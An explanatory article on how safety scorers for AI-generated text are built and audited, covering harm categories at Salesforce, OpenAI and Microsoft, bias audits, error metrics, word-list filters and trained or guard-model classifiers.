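# Scoring AI-generated text for toxicity, hate, bias and related harms: how rule-and-model classifiers are built and audited

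## What an output safety score is and what its categories mean

An output safety score is a number that a program, called a scorer, assigns to a piece of AI-generated text to show how likely the text is to be harmful, or how harmful it would be. Companies that use language models, which write text in answer to a prompt, often run each reply through a scorer before a customer or employee reads it. The scorer usually returns a category score, mostly between 0 and 1, for each kind of harm its designers chose to look for, such as hate or violence. It may also return an overall score, which summarises the category scores, and a flag, which is the yes-or-no result of comparing a score with a threshold. The deployer, the organisation that uses the scorer in its product, decides what to do with the results.

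Some scorers use a rule layer, which matches text against hand-written word lists and patterns. Others use a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to assign text to harm categories. Hybrid scorers use both. The Einstein Trust Layer, which sits between Salesforce's customer-relationship software and the language models that write text for it, contains a hybrid scorer that combines a profanity filter with Salesforce's own classifier.

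### From the model to the customer-service agent

Salesforce's *Follow the Response Journey*, a training unit for its users, traces one reply drafted for a service agent whose customer cannot upgrade a credit card. The software builds a prompt from a template, the customer's record and some help articles, replaces personal details with placeholders, and sends the result to an OpenAI model. The model returns an apology, a note that some cards require a minimum credit score, and a question about what went wrong. The Trust Layer scores this text and restores the customer's real name before showing it to the agent, who can send, edit or ignore it. An audit trail stores the prompt, the original reply, the scores and any feedback.

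The calling application gets back little more than a flag and a list of category scores. In a sample result that Salesforce publishes for developers, the flag, a field named isDetected, is false for a story that opens in "sunny San Diego", and profanity and violence both score 0. Salesforce's *Toxicity Scoring with Models API* explains that true indicates high confidence that the text contains toxic language, while false means only that the model detected none. So a result of false for Jessica's reply is weaker evidence than a result of true would be.

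A safety score does not itself block a reply. OpenAI's guide to its scorer, *Moderation*, tells developers to use scores as signals for their own policy and warns that even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. Salesforce's *Trust Layer* recommends that a person check most replies before end users see them, and says the company that sends a reply has final responsibility for it.

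The direction of the overall score also needs checking, because an alert written for the wrong direction would let toxic replies through and block safe ones. In Jessica's case, 1 means most toxic. In Salesforce's *Inside the Einstein Trust Layer* (2023), an earlier account of the same product, 1 means safest. *Toxic check*, from another vendor, Writer, treats a score below 0.5 as toxic.

### The categories and their definitions

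Much of the vocabulary goes back to Perspective API, a free comment-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Jigsaw plans to close the service after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that would probably make someone leave a discussion. Because this definition depends on a comment's effect on other readers, it suits a newspaper's comment section better than a bank's message to one customer. Perspective also scores insults, profanity, identity attacks, threats and sexually explicit text.

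Salesforce's 2023 list had seven categories. Its definition of toxicity, the first category, repeated Perspective's almost word for word, and its definition of sexual content matches OpenAI's. Combining two vocabularies probably explains why the list has separate entries for hate and identity, which overlap heavily. Salesforce has since dropped the general toxicity category, leaving six, though the training unit about Jessica names only five.

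The terms have these usual meanings:

- Hate is content that expresses or promotes hatred of people for a protected characteristic such as race, religion, disability or sexual orientation.
- An identity attack is a negative or offensive comment aimed at someone because of who they are. Salesforce extends this to characteristics that have no special protection.
- Harassment is abusive language towards any target at all.
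- Violence covers either the depiction of violence or only its promotion, depending on the vendor.
- Self-harm includes suicide, cutting and eating disorders. Salesforce's nearest category, physical harm, also takes in unsafe advice.
- Sexual content is text meant to arouse, or text that advertises sexual services. OpenAI exempts sex education and wellness.
- Profanity is swearing and obscene language, whether or not it has a target.

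Microsoft divides the field into four harm categories. A fifth row in its table, task adherence, concerns whether an AI agent follows instructions, which is a different matter. The lists line up only roughly:

| Content | Salesforce (6) | OpenAI (13) | Microsoft (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatred of a protected group | Hate | hate; hate/threatening | Hate and Fairness |
| Attack on someone's identity | Identity | hate or harassment, depending on the target | Hate and Fairness |
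| Harassment of anyone | No separate category | harassment; harassment/threatening | Within Hate and Fairness |
| Violence | Violence | violence; violence/graphic | Violence |
| Self-harm | Physical Harm | self-harm; self-harm/intent; self-harm/instructions | Self-Harm |
| Sexual content | Sexual Content | sexual; sexual/minors | Sexual |
| Advice on breaking the law | No separate category | illicit; illicit/violent | No separate category |
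| Swearing | Profanity | No separate category | No separate category |

The same sentence can fit one provider's definition of violence and not another's. OpenAI's violence category includes any content that depicts physical injury, so under a literal reading it covers a retailer's message that says "I'm sorry to hear you broke your wrist when the ladder gave way." Salesforce's category is for language that promotes or glorifies violence or harm, and Microsoft's is for physical actions intended to hurt, so neither covers an accident with a ladder.

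The category for "Chess players are all idiots" also depends on whose definitions are used. OpenAI gives chess players as an example of a group without protected status, so the remark counts as harassment. Under Salesforce's definitions it is an identity attack. Microsoft's closest category is Hate and Fairness, which includes harassment and bullying. Microsoft gives "I hate you! You are so stupid." as an example of low severity in that category. OpenAI's definitions would make that harassment, but it doesn't clearly fit any of Salesforce's six categories, since it contains no swearing and mentions nobody's identity. The old toxicity category would have covered it. These classifications are interpretations of the published definitions, and a classifier's scores may not follow the wording because it learns from labelled examples.

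The lists also change. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) described OpenAI's original scorer with eight categories. By 2024 there were eleven, according to *Digital Guardians* (2025), and OpenAI has since added the two for illicit advice. *Digital Guardians*, a test on comments from German newspapers, treated OpenAI's overall flag as a hate speech label, so a comment flagged only for self-harm would have counted as hateful. Anyone comparing flags between products or years can make the same mistake. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) mapped existing lists onto its own seven hazards and found no counterpart in Microsoft's list for four of them.

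Better drafting would only partly fix this, because people disagree about the judgments themselves. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed to some extent about 85% of the comments. Even when they all agreed that a comment was toxic, they differed on the type of toxicity, such as whether it was a threat or an insult. A deployer should therefore be wary of acting on small differences between scores for similar categories.

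### Two meanings of bias

None of the three lists has a category called "bias", although Microsoft uses "fairness" in a category name. "Bias" covers two problems, and a scorer can help with only one of them.

A text can itself contain a stereotype. Microsoft gives "Old people should not be hired to work, especially with computers" as an example of medium-severity content under Hate and Fairness, and the sentence alone contains enough information for a scorer to detect the stereotype. *SHARP* (2026), a method for grading social harm in model replies, similarly checks a single response for three indicators of inequitable treatment. It combines them as √((f₁² + f₂² + f₃²)/3), so that one strong cue outweighs several faint ones. For example, values of 0.9, 0 and 0 give 0.52, where a plain average would give 0.3. *SHARP* explicitly excludes differences between groups of people from its scope.

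The other problem is unequal treatment. In this invented example, two customers whose records match except for the name send the bank the same message about a failed card upgrade. Greg Baker gets the reply, "Happy to help, Greg. Which step failed? I can restart the application now." Lakisha Washington gets, "Happy to help, Lakisha. Please note that this card requires a minimum credit score." Both replies are courteous and accurate, and a scorer should give each close to 0 in every category, even though the difference between them may be unfair.

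Real models produce differences of this polite kind. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) asked the chatbot Grok 4 about splitting the bill on a second date, changing only the user's stated sex. For the man, one answer supported splitting and two assumed he would rather pay. For the woman, every answer assumed she wanted the other person to pay.

One pair of replies still proves little, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, worked through this problem at OpenAI. One of their prompts asked for "ECE" projects, which ChatGPT took sometimes as education and sometimes as engineering. If every user has an even chance of either reading, a quarter of all female-male pairs will show the woman receiving education and the man engineering, by luck alone. Another quarter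 will show the reverse. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted one rate from the other:

H(A, B) = average over prompts of (rate of stereotyped pairs − rate of reversed pairs)

Here A and B are the two groups of names, and H is 0 when the name makes no difference. On average, fewer than 0.1% of pairs over random English prompts showed harmful gender stereotypes, as judged by a language model. The rate exceeded 2% when an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was asked to write a story. The judge's ratings matched human ratings well on gender but less well on race, so the results on race are less reliable. A rate as low as 0.1% can't be measured by reading a few dozen replies or scoring a single one.

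Such audits can also find almost no difference. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) gave four small models the same medical cases under sixteen names and collected 30 responses per name from each model. Llama 3.2 gave an average pain rating of 7.33 for every name, and Gemma 3's averages ranged only from 7.67 to 7.83. These results suggest that names have little effect on pain ratings in those models, but they don't show that the same is true for other signals or tasks.

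The Trust Layer offers some protection against the name problem, since it replaces names with placeholders before the model receives the prompt. Where the masking works, the model cannot distinguish Greg from Lakisha by name, but it still receives text in their own writing styles. Harvey (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, found that Amazon's shopping chatbot Rufus gave lower-quality answers to prompts in minoritized English dialects, and that typing errors widened the gap. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this quality-of-service bias from representational bias (stereotypes) and allocational bias (who gets the job or the loan). *LangFair* (2025), a software package for bias testing, likewise separates its toxicity measures from those that compare groups. A deployer cannot tell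 from low toxicity scores whether it serves its customers equally.

### Probability and severity

Salesforce describes its score as the likelihood that a text contains harmful content, and OpenAI describes its own as the model's confidence. Scores of 0.9 for profanity and 0.4 for violence therefore don't mean the swearing is worse than the violence. A mild swear word can score near 1 because it is unmistakable, while a veiled threat can score far lower.

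Severity is a separate quantity that measures how bad it would be to show the text to someone. Microsoft grades text from 0 to 7 in each category. For hate and fairness, "I hate cats." is level 0, "I hate you." is level 2, and the top levels include calls for violence against a group and praise for such violence. Deployers can also use a shorter scale of 0, 2, 4 and 6, in which each value covers two neighbouring levels. Oddly, level 2 includes, by its description, positive or protective statements about identity groups, so a defence of a minority is at the same level as "I hate you."

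A low severity threshold in Microsoft's filter catches the most content because it flags everything from low severity upwards, yet Microsoft labels it the least restrictive setting in its table. The labels appear to be reversed, and the described behaviour is the safer guide.

Google's *Safety and content filters* includes a sample blocked reply that scores 0.95 for probability and 0.43 for severity in the dangerous content category, meaning that it almost certainly belongs in the category but is only moderately harmful. Google notes that text can also have a low probability score and a high severity score. A deployer whose scorer returns only probabilities has to make its own judgment of severity, for instance by reviewing possible threats at a much lower score than possible swearing.

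### Measuring errors

To find out how often a scorer is wrong, someone has to label a set of texts by hand and compare the labels with the flags. Suppose reviewers label 10,000 generated replies, of which 100 are harmful, with these (invented) results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

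Recall is the share of harmful texts that the scorer flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The miss rate is the remaining 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the scorer flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, here 80 of 278, or 29%. About seven in ten flags are therefore false alarms, even though the scorer flags only one in fifty harmless texts.

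F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only when both precision and recall are high. Here it is 0.42. Accuracy, the share of all texts that the scorer gets right, is 97.8%, but a scorer that never flagged anything would reach 99%.

Harmful content can be even rarer in real traffic. In random samples of OpenAI's traffic, Markov and colleagues found hateful content in 0.17% of cases. At that frequency, a classifier with the recall and false-positive rate in the table would have a precision of about 6%. Because harms were rare, simple agreement between human labellers and auditors could also look arbitrarily high, so the team audited samples rich in likely harms and computed F1 instead.

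All these figures depend on one threshold, but two other measures summarise a scorer over every threshold. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and guessing gives an area equal to the share of harmful texts, which is 0.01 in the example. When harms are rare, the second curve is usually more informative. The scorer in the table looks strong on a ROC curve, with 80% recall at a 2% false-positive rate, but the precision-recall curve shows that its precision at that recall is only 29%.

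Even a high area under the curve depends on how the labels were defined. Markov and colleagues compared their scorer with Perspective by the area under the precision-recall curve. On texts labelled by OpenAI's definition of hate, OpenAI's scorer led by 0.80 to 0.69. On Jigsaw's collection of toxic comments, Perspective led on four of five labels, including toxicity, where it led by 0.98 to 0.93. Some of those categories matched only approximately, but the pattern is what one would expect if each scorer had learned its own maker's definition of harm. A deployer whose definition differs from both will need its own labels to judge how well either scorer would work for it.

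## How word lists and pattern rules detect harm

Each word or pattern in a scorer's rule layer belongs to a category, and a match counts as evidence of that category of harm. Rules are probably best suited to detecting profanity, which is what Salesforce's rules target, because profanity depends mostly on which words appear and much less on what the sentence means.

### From text to match

The filter first standardizes the text by changing capitals to lower case and replacing variant characters, such as the full-width Latin letters found in Japanese text, with ordinary ones. Some filters also strip accents, which can cause errors, such as turning the Spanish "año" (year) into "ano" (anus). The filter then splits the text into words at spaces and punctuation marks and compares each word with the list.

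A whole-word entry matches only that word. A stem entry matches every word that starts with it, so the stem "crap" covers "crappy" but also "crappie", a North American fish. A regular expression, a compact notation for a set of strings, can be more exact. Applied to whole words, `crap(py)?` matches only "crap" and "crappy". The filter then discards any match inside a listed exception, such as a book title. For each remaining match, it returns the category and the span, the matched stretch of the original text.

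In pseudocode, with a tiny invented list:

```
list = [ ("ass",  whole word, profanity),
         ("dick", whole word, profanity),
         ("crap", stem,       profanity) ]
exceptions = [ "moby dick" ]

function check(text):
    clean = lowercase(standardise_characters(text))
    words = split(clean), keeping each word's position
    safe  = positions of every exception phrase in clean
    hits  = []
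    for each word in words:
        if the word lies inside safe: go to the next word
        for each (term, mode, category) in list:
            if (mode is whole word and word equals term)
            or (mode is stem and word starts with term):
                add (category, original text at that position) to hits
    return hits
```

| Sentence | Result |
|---|---|
| Sorry about the CRAPPY wifi. | profanity: "CRAPPY", characters 17–22 |
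| Buy classic watches online. | no match |
| Your copy of Moby Dick has shipped. | no match, because of the exception |
| Dick will call you back on Tuesday. | profanity: "Dick", characters 1–4 |

The sentence about watches comes from the documentation of *LeoProfanity*, a small filter library that also does not flag it. The last result is a false alarm. The filter could ignore "Dick" with a capital letter, but then it would miss the insult at the start of a sentence.

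### Where the lists come from

Many word lists are written by hand. Shutterstock, a picture library, made the most studied one, *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, to keep rude words out of its search suggestions. Its test for an entry was "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?", and the company admits that the answer is subjective. That test makes sense for autocomplete, where leaving out "sex" or "nude" is a minor inconvenience, but it is a poor way to decide whether a paragraph about sexual health is harmful. The list also has no harm categories, so a deployer must either assign all of it to one category or sort the words by hand.

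The University of Turin publishes HurtLex, a word list translated from Italian, in more than 50 languages. *Hurtlex*, by Bassignana, Basile and Patti, describes how they built it from 1,138 Italian entries in 17 categories, which the linguist Tullio De Mauro had compiled for a parliamentary committee on intolerance and hate. They removed duplicates and words listed only as part of an idiom, such as "crocodile" from "crocodile tears", which left 1,072 entries. They then looked up each word's senses in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary that links words with the same meaning, and judged by hand which senses were offensive. "Finocchio", for example, can be fennel, a station on the Rome metro or an insult for a gay man. BabelNet supplied equivalents in 53 languages for the senses they kept.

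HurtLex comes in two versions. The conservative one contains only translations of offensive senses. The inclusive one adds senses that are negative or that people use as insults only metaphorically, so it could include an English word like "fennel". These judgments were hard to make consistently. Two experts choosing from three labels agreed on 87.6% of a sample of 200 senses, but two other experts choosing from four labels agreed on only 61%.

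De Mauro's categories also differ from those of a safety policy. They include animals, plants and words for the seven deadly sins, and a deployer has to decide whether each counts as hate, harassment or neither. Even a clearly negative word can be a poor sign of hate. In about 6,000 Italian tweets on immigration and minorities, Bassignana and colleagues found that words such as "terrorismo" (terrorism) and "ladro" (thief) were rarer in more hateful or aggressive tweets.

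Researchers expand other lists by mining data. In *Evolving Hate Speech Online*, Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini (2025) reduced six lists to 749 English words, then searched social media posts for words that people used in similar ways. They represented each word as a vector, a row of numbers computed from the contexts in which it appears. A word became a candidate if its vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 with the vector of a listed word (1 means that the vectors point in the same direction). People then checked the candidates and rejected 36%. The results depend on the starting words. Hatebase, one of the six lists, contains "India" as a slur, and Ali and colleagues removed the word because it would have made the names of other countries candidates.

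Word lists refined with labelled data can also contain strange entries. One research team refined Hatebase using tweets that people had labelled for hate speech. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran the refined list on web pages in *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), and its five most frequent matches included "married to" and "of white". Presumably both phrases were common in the hateful tweets.

### What rules do well

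Rules are fast, even with long lists. For whole words, a program can use a hash table, which computes a storage position from the word itself and checks only that position. For phrases and strings inside words, the Aho–Corasick algorithm finds every entry in one pass. It first merges the entries into a tree of letters, with links that show where to resume after a failed match. Suppose the list contains "crap" and "ass" and the text is "crass". After "cra", the tree continues only with "p", but the next letter is "s". The program follows a link to the "a" of "ass" instead of starting over, and the next two letters complete that entry. The running time grows with the length of the text and the number of matches, and hardly at all with the size of the list.

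Rules are also predictable because the same text and list always give the same result, so a tester can reproduce any complaint. People who can read the list can see why a text matched. GitHub's programming assistant Copilot once stored a list of 1,170 blocked words as hashes, which are scrambled codes that hide the words. According to NYU's *Banned*, research by Brendan Dolan-Gavitt showed that the list included "Israel", "Palestine" and "liberal".

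A deployer with its own copy of a list can add a word as soon as it causes trouble, without retraining a model. Public lists change more slowly. Ecosyste.ms' *List-of-Dirty-Naughty-Obscene-and-Otherwise-Bad-Words issue stats* counted 99 proposed changes to the Shutterstock list. The maintainers had accepted 18, and proposals took almost two years to close on average. The Shutterstock list is now unmaintained. Its successor, *LDNOOBW V2*, merges other public lists into more than 50,000 words in 75 languages, but it still needs review by native speakers, so the entries in a given language may not have been checked by anyone fluent.

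### Where string matching fails

A filter that searches for strings anywhere in a text will find "ass" in "classic" and an obscenity in the town name Scunthorpe. Matching whole words mostly fixes this in English, but Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words. A filter for those languages can search for raw strings or use a program that guesses the word boundaries, sometimes wrongly. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) searched for raw strings in Mandarin when they tested HurtLex in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. *Handling Exceptions in NG List-Based Keyword Filtering*, a Japanese developer's article, gives the example of a filter for "baku" that also blanks out the first part of "baku-agari", meaning sky-high. The article's remedy is a list of exceptions that someone has to anticipate individually.

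Exact matching still flags a listed word when it is used in an innocent sense. The security writer Troy Hunt found that PayPal once rejected the name "Super awesome facial cream" because of the word "facial". HurtLex sorts word senses carefully, but the filter compares only strings, so an Italian recipe for fennel matches "finocchio" just as the insult does. Sabadin and colleagues used HurtLex's conservative version and still had to remove very common words first, including the English "people".

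Quotation and reclaimed use, in which members of a group adopt a slur for themselves, cause the same problem. A list that contains "queer" flags both "We fought hard for queer rights" and "That's only natural for a queer like you". Learned filters can behave this way too. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, found that AutoMod, the machine-learning chat filter of the streaming site Twitch, relied heavily on slurs. They took 110 offensive messages that AutoMod had let through and replaced the names of groups with slurs, and AutoMod then blocked all of them. They also had a language model write inoffensive sentences, some educational or empowering, around 20 sensitive words and phrases. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these on a middle setting and 98.5% on the strictest.

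String matching also misses harmful text. People alter spellings to get past filters, and a pattern broad enough to catch the variants will tend to catch harmless words as well. HurtLex stores dictionary forms, so "rubare" (to steal) doesn't match "rubano" (they steal) unless the filter first reduces every word to its dictionary form. Arabic attaches "and" and "the" to the following word, so a simple whole-word match misses the listed word. A change of script can also prevent matches. The Hindi entries in HurtLex matched nothing in the test sentences of Sabadin and colleagues, which were in Hindi but used Latin letters. In any language, string matching misses hateful sentences that contain no listed word.

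### What one list removed from the web

The best-documented use of a list on real text is C4, a collection of web pages that Google used to train language models. Its makers took a copy of the web from April 2019 and, among other cleaning steps, deleted every page that contained any word on the Shutterstock list. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared the result with a version that skipped this step. The list had cut the collection from 395 million pages to 365 million (about 8%), and from 198 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks) to 156 billion (about 21%). The deleted pages were therefore, on average, more than three times as long as those that remained. This is to be expected, because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word and one match was enough to delete it.

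Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, holding 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Among the identity terms they checked, mentions of sexual orientation were the most likely to be deleted. In a sample they read by hand, 22% of the pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of these pages were the kind the list was meant to remove, but it also deleted discussions of same-sex marriage.

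The largest differences were between dialects. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% in White-aligned English. The pages' writers were unknown, so a model trained on 60 million tweets inferred the dialect from the wording. If that model treats some of the listed words as typical of African American English, part of the gap comes from how dialect was inferred. The rates are also for whole web pages, which contain far more words that could match the list than a chatbot's short reply does.

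The filter also seems to have missed some pages. Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset* reports that the Washington Post found more than 72,000 instances of "swastika" in C4, although the word is on the list. The rule should have deleted every page containing a listed word, so the matching may have had gaps, or the newspaper may have used a different copy of C4.

Dodge and colleagues advised against using blocklists to build such collections. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a filter that scored web addresses, rather than page text, by the listed words in them, weighted by severity. It also blocked 4.6 million domains. A medical page with an unremarkable address could pass this stage regardless of the words in its text.

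Stranisci and Hardmeier later found that the original list also removes mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. They ran it on web pages from August 2024 and counted the named people in the sentences it removed. The list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For people with origins in formerly colonised countries, the figures were 3% for women and 1.6% for men. Some of this gap reflects the list's sexual vocabulary. Across the word lists and classifiers in the study, pornographic actor was the occupation most often removed among Western women.

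In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) examined 72,659 sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The Shutterstock list flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. These rates would be much lower in ordinary text, because every sentence in this set had already set off a filter. Two linguistics students reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged, though the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the filters disagreed.

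The same study tested three guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether text is harmful. Two of them agreed with the old word list at a kappa of about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed only weakly with the other three filters, two of which were trained classifiers.

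## How a trained classifier turns text into category scores

A trained classifier can catch threats that a word list can't, such as "Come near my sister again and you won't walk home," which contains only ordinary words. It can do this if its training examples included enough similar sentences that people had labelled as threats. A training program adjusts millions of numbers inside the classifier, called weights, until its scores roughly match the labels, so nobody writes rules for it.

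### One output per category

Salesforce describes the trained part of its hybrid scorer as a DistilBERT-base model. DistilBERT is a smaller, faster version of BERT, a language model Google published in 2018. Both are encoders, which process a whole text at once and turn it into numbers, whereas a chatbot produces text one piece at a time.

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a vector. The model's layers then update every vector using the vectors around it, so "shoot" ends up with different numbers in "shoot the guard" and "shoot the wedding photos". One vector (768 numbers in DistilBERT) serves as a summary of the text. For each category, the classifier multiplies those numbers by that category's weights and adds up the results. The total is a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The sigmoid function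 squeezes the logit z into a score between 0 and 1:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88, and a logit of −2 gives 0.12. Each category has its own sigmoid, so the scores don't have to add up to 1, and a text can score high for both hate and violence.

During training, the program measures how far each score p is from its label y, which is 1 if the text belongs to the category and 0 if it doesn't. The usual measure is binary cross-entropy:

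loss = −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

Suppose a classifier has two categories, hate and violence, and reviewers have labelled the sentence about the sister as violence but not hate. Early in training, the numbers might be:

| Category | Label y | Logit z | Score p | Loss | p − y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0 | −1.0 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Violence | 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | −0.38 |

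The average loss is 0.39. The last column is the slope of each loss, which is how fast the loss rises as the logit rises. The hate slope is positive and the violence slope is negative, so the program should lower the hate logit and raise the violence logit. Subtracting each slope from its logit would change the hate score to 0.22 and the violence score to 0.71, and cut the average loss to 0.30. A real training program can't change the logits directly. It makes small changes to the weights, which also shift the scores of every other text, and repeats this over many batches of examples. Confident mistakes produce the largest losses. A violence score of 0.01 for this sentence would have produced a loss of 4.6, about ten times the violence loss in the table.

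OpenAI's 2022 scorer produced the same kind of outputs from a different base model. Markov and colleagues took a small GPT model and replaced its last layer with eight small networks, one per category. They found that the categories interfered with each other less than they did in a single network with eight outputs.

The loss rewards a correct score regardless of which parts of the text produced it. To see what their classifier relied on, Markov and colleagues deleted tokens from training examples for as long as the score stayed at 0.8 or higher. The average example shrank from 722 characters to 16. They estimated that about 97% of the remaining key tokens were unsafe, but some of the others were irrelevant symbols such as full stops. In separate tests, the "#" sign alone raised hate scores, probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets. A trained classifier can therefore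 rely on a few characters almost as heavily as a word list does, but without a list that people can inspect.

### Cutting up long replies

BERT-type models usually accept only 512 or 1,024 tokens, according to Salesforce's *SFR-Guard*, an account of the company's safety classifiers. A limit of 512 tokens is roughly 380 English words, enough for a short customer-service message but not for a report. Salesforce's program divided longer texts into pieces, scored each piece and combined the scores. A 1,300-token report, for instance, would become two pieces of 512 tokens and one of 276.

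Cutting a text into pieces can separate a sentence from the words that explain it. If one piece ends with "The blackmailer's letter read:" and the next opens with the letter, the classifier scores the threat without the words that mark it as a quotation. Two pieces can also look harmless apart but be harmful together. Overlapping the pieces helps with sentences near a cut, but it takes more computing and can't connect the first page of a report with the last.

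Some newer encoders accept longer texts. Opir, a family of small encoder-based safety classifiers (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026), takes up to 4,096 tokens of input, which can be a prompt, a reply or both. It encodes the names of the candidate categories along with the text, so a deployer can try a new category without retraining. Stepanov and Smechov report a median time below 30 milliseconds for a text of 1,024 tokens.

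### Getting a score from a guard model

Guard models give their judgment as text. Before producing each token, a language model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The guard for Southeast Asian languages described in *SEALGuard* (2025) has a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens. It treats the most probable first token, "safe" or "unsafe", as its decision, which produces a flag without a score.

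A score comes from comparing the logits of the two words, written ℓ here:

score = e^(ℓ_unsafe) / (e^(ℓ_unsafe) + e^(ℓ_safe))

*Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) uses this formula with the single letters U and S in place of "unsafe" and "safe". If the logits are 4.0 for "unsafe" and 2.5 for "safe", the score is 0.82, which is not necessarily a true probability. The formula is again the sigmoid, applied to the difference between the logits (here 1.5), so a guard model and an encoder compute their final scores in much the same way.

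The formula ignores every token except "safe" and "unsafe". Suppose a model gives "unsafe" a probability of 3%, "safe" 1%, and words that don't answer the question the remaining 96%. The score is 0.75, which looks fairly confident even though the two labels together received only 4% of the probability. Logging that combined probability would reveal such cases.

Variant spellings also complicate scoring, because "Yes", "yes" and " yes" with a leading space can be separate tokens. IBM's guard models, described in *Granite Guardian* (2024), add up the probabilities of all likely tokens that contain "yes" and do the same for "no". If "Yes" has a probability of 0.5, "yes" 0.1 and "No" 0.3, the unsafe score is 0.6 out of 0.9, or 0.67. Without the lower-case variant, it would be 0.63.

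A one-word answer gives only one overall score. To get category scores, a deployer can ask a separate question for each category, which multiplies the computation, or have the model name the categories that apply. NVIDIA uses the second method. Its prompt, reproduced in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, lists 23 categories, and the model names those that the text violates, so the deployer gets names but no number for each. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard adds a middle grade, labeling text as safe, controversial or unsafe, according to *Qwen3Guard*, a page of Mozilla.ai's documentation.

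### Policies supplied at run time

Most classifiers learn a fixed set of categories in training, but with gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models from OpenAI, the deployer sends its own written policy along with the text to be classified. In one setup, described on Mozilla.ai's page *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the program puts the policy in the system message, which holds a model's standing instructions, and adds an instruction to end the reply with VIOLATION or SAFE. The model writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies, then gives its verdict.

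Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, wrote such a policy for its own trials. It lists nine kinds of violation and makes an exception for sensitive topics in education, news, fiction or prevention. Its six examples include a question about the deadliest terrorist attacks in history, which the policy labels safe. A bank could add a rule against promising customers a loan and use it the same day without new training data.

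It is less clear how well the model follows several policies at once. In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), gpt-oss-safeguard-120b had a multi-policy accuracy of 46.3%, and the smaller 20b version had 43.6%. OpenAI gave the model multiple policies together and counted a result as correct only if it matched the reference label for every policy. If a text breaks two policies, the result is wrong if the model finds only one, or if it finds both and wrongly adds a third.

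That is a demanding test, and a model can score 46.3% even when most of its individual judgments are right. If errors were independent, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each of ten policies, or 85.7% on each of five, would match them all in 46.3% of cases. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so a deployer can't work out the accuracy on a single one. The comparison with other models is more useful. On the same test, the general-purpose model GPT-5-thinking scored 43.2%, the ordinary gpt-oss-120b scored 32.5%, and an internal OpenAI model called Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%.

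OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform a model that reasons from a policy, and that the reasoning takes a lot of time and computing power. OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content Safety Reasoner should assess. The written reasoning can also include rules that aren't in the deployer's policy, so a reviewer checking a verdict has to go back to the policy.

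Reasoning may add little to a plain safe-or-unsafe decision. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared a guard with 2 billion parameters (weights) that gives only a label with two guards that reason first. On tests of harmful replies, the label-only guard averaged 77.31, close to the reasoning guards' 76.56 and 77.14.

### Training data and labels at Salesforce

Salesforce trained its DistilBERT model on what it calls a "legally approved" dataset of more than 2.3 million texts. Size alone is weak evidence of quality, since a large dataset can contain very few examples of a rare harm.

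Salesforce's SFR-Guard is a family of safety models. The first generation consisted of fine-tuned classifiers, including BERT, DistilBERT and Flan-T5, that produced yes-or-no outputs. One classifier detected toxicity and another detected prompt injection, meaning attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. For the second generation, Salesforce fine-tuned Phi-3-mini, a small language model from Microsoft, to detect both. Phi-3-mini performed poorly with a prompt alone but beat the BERT-type models after fine-tuning. It can process 128,000 tokens at once, so Salesforce no longer has to split long texts.

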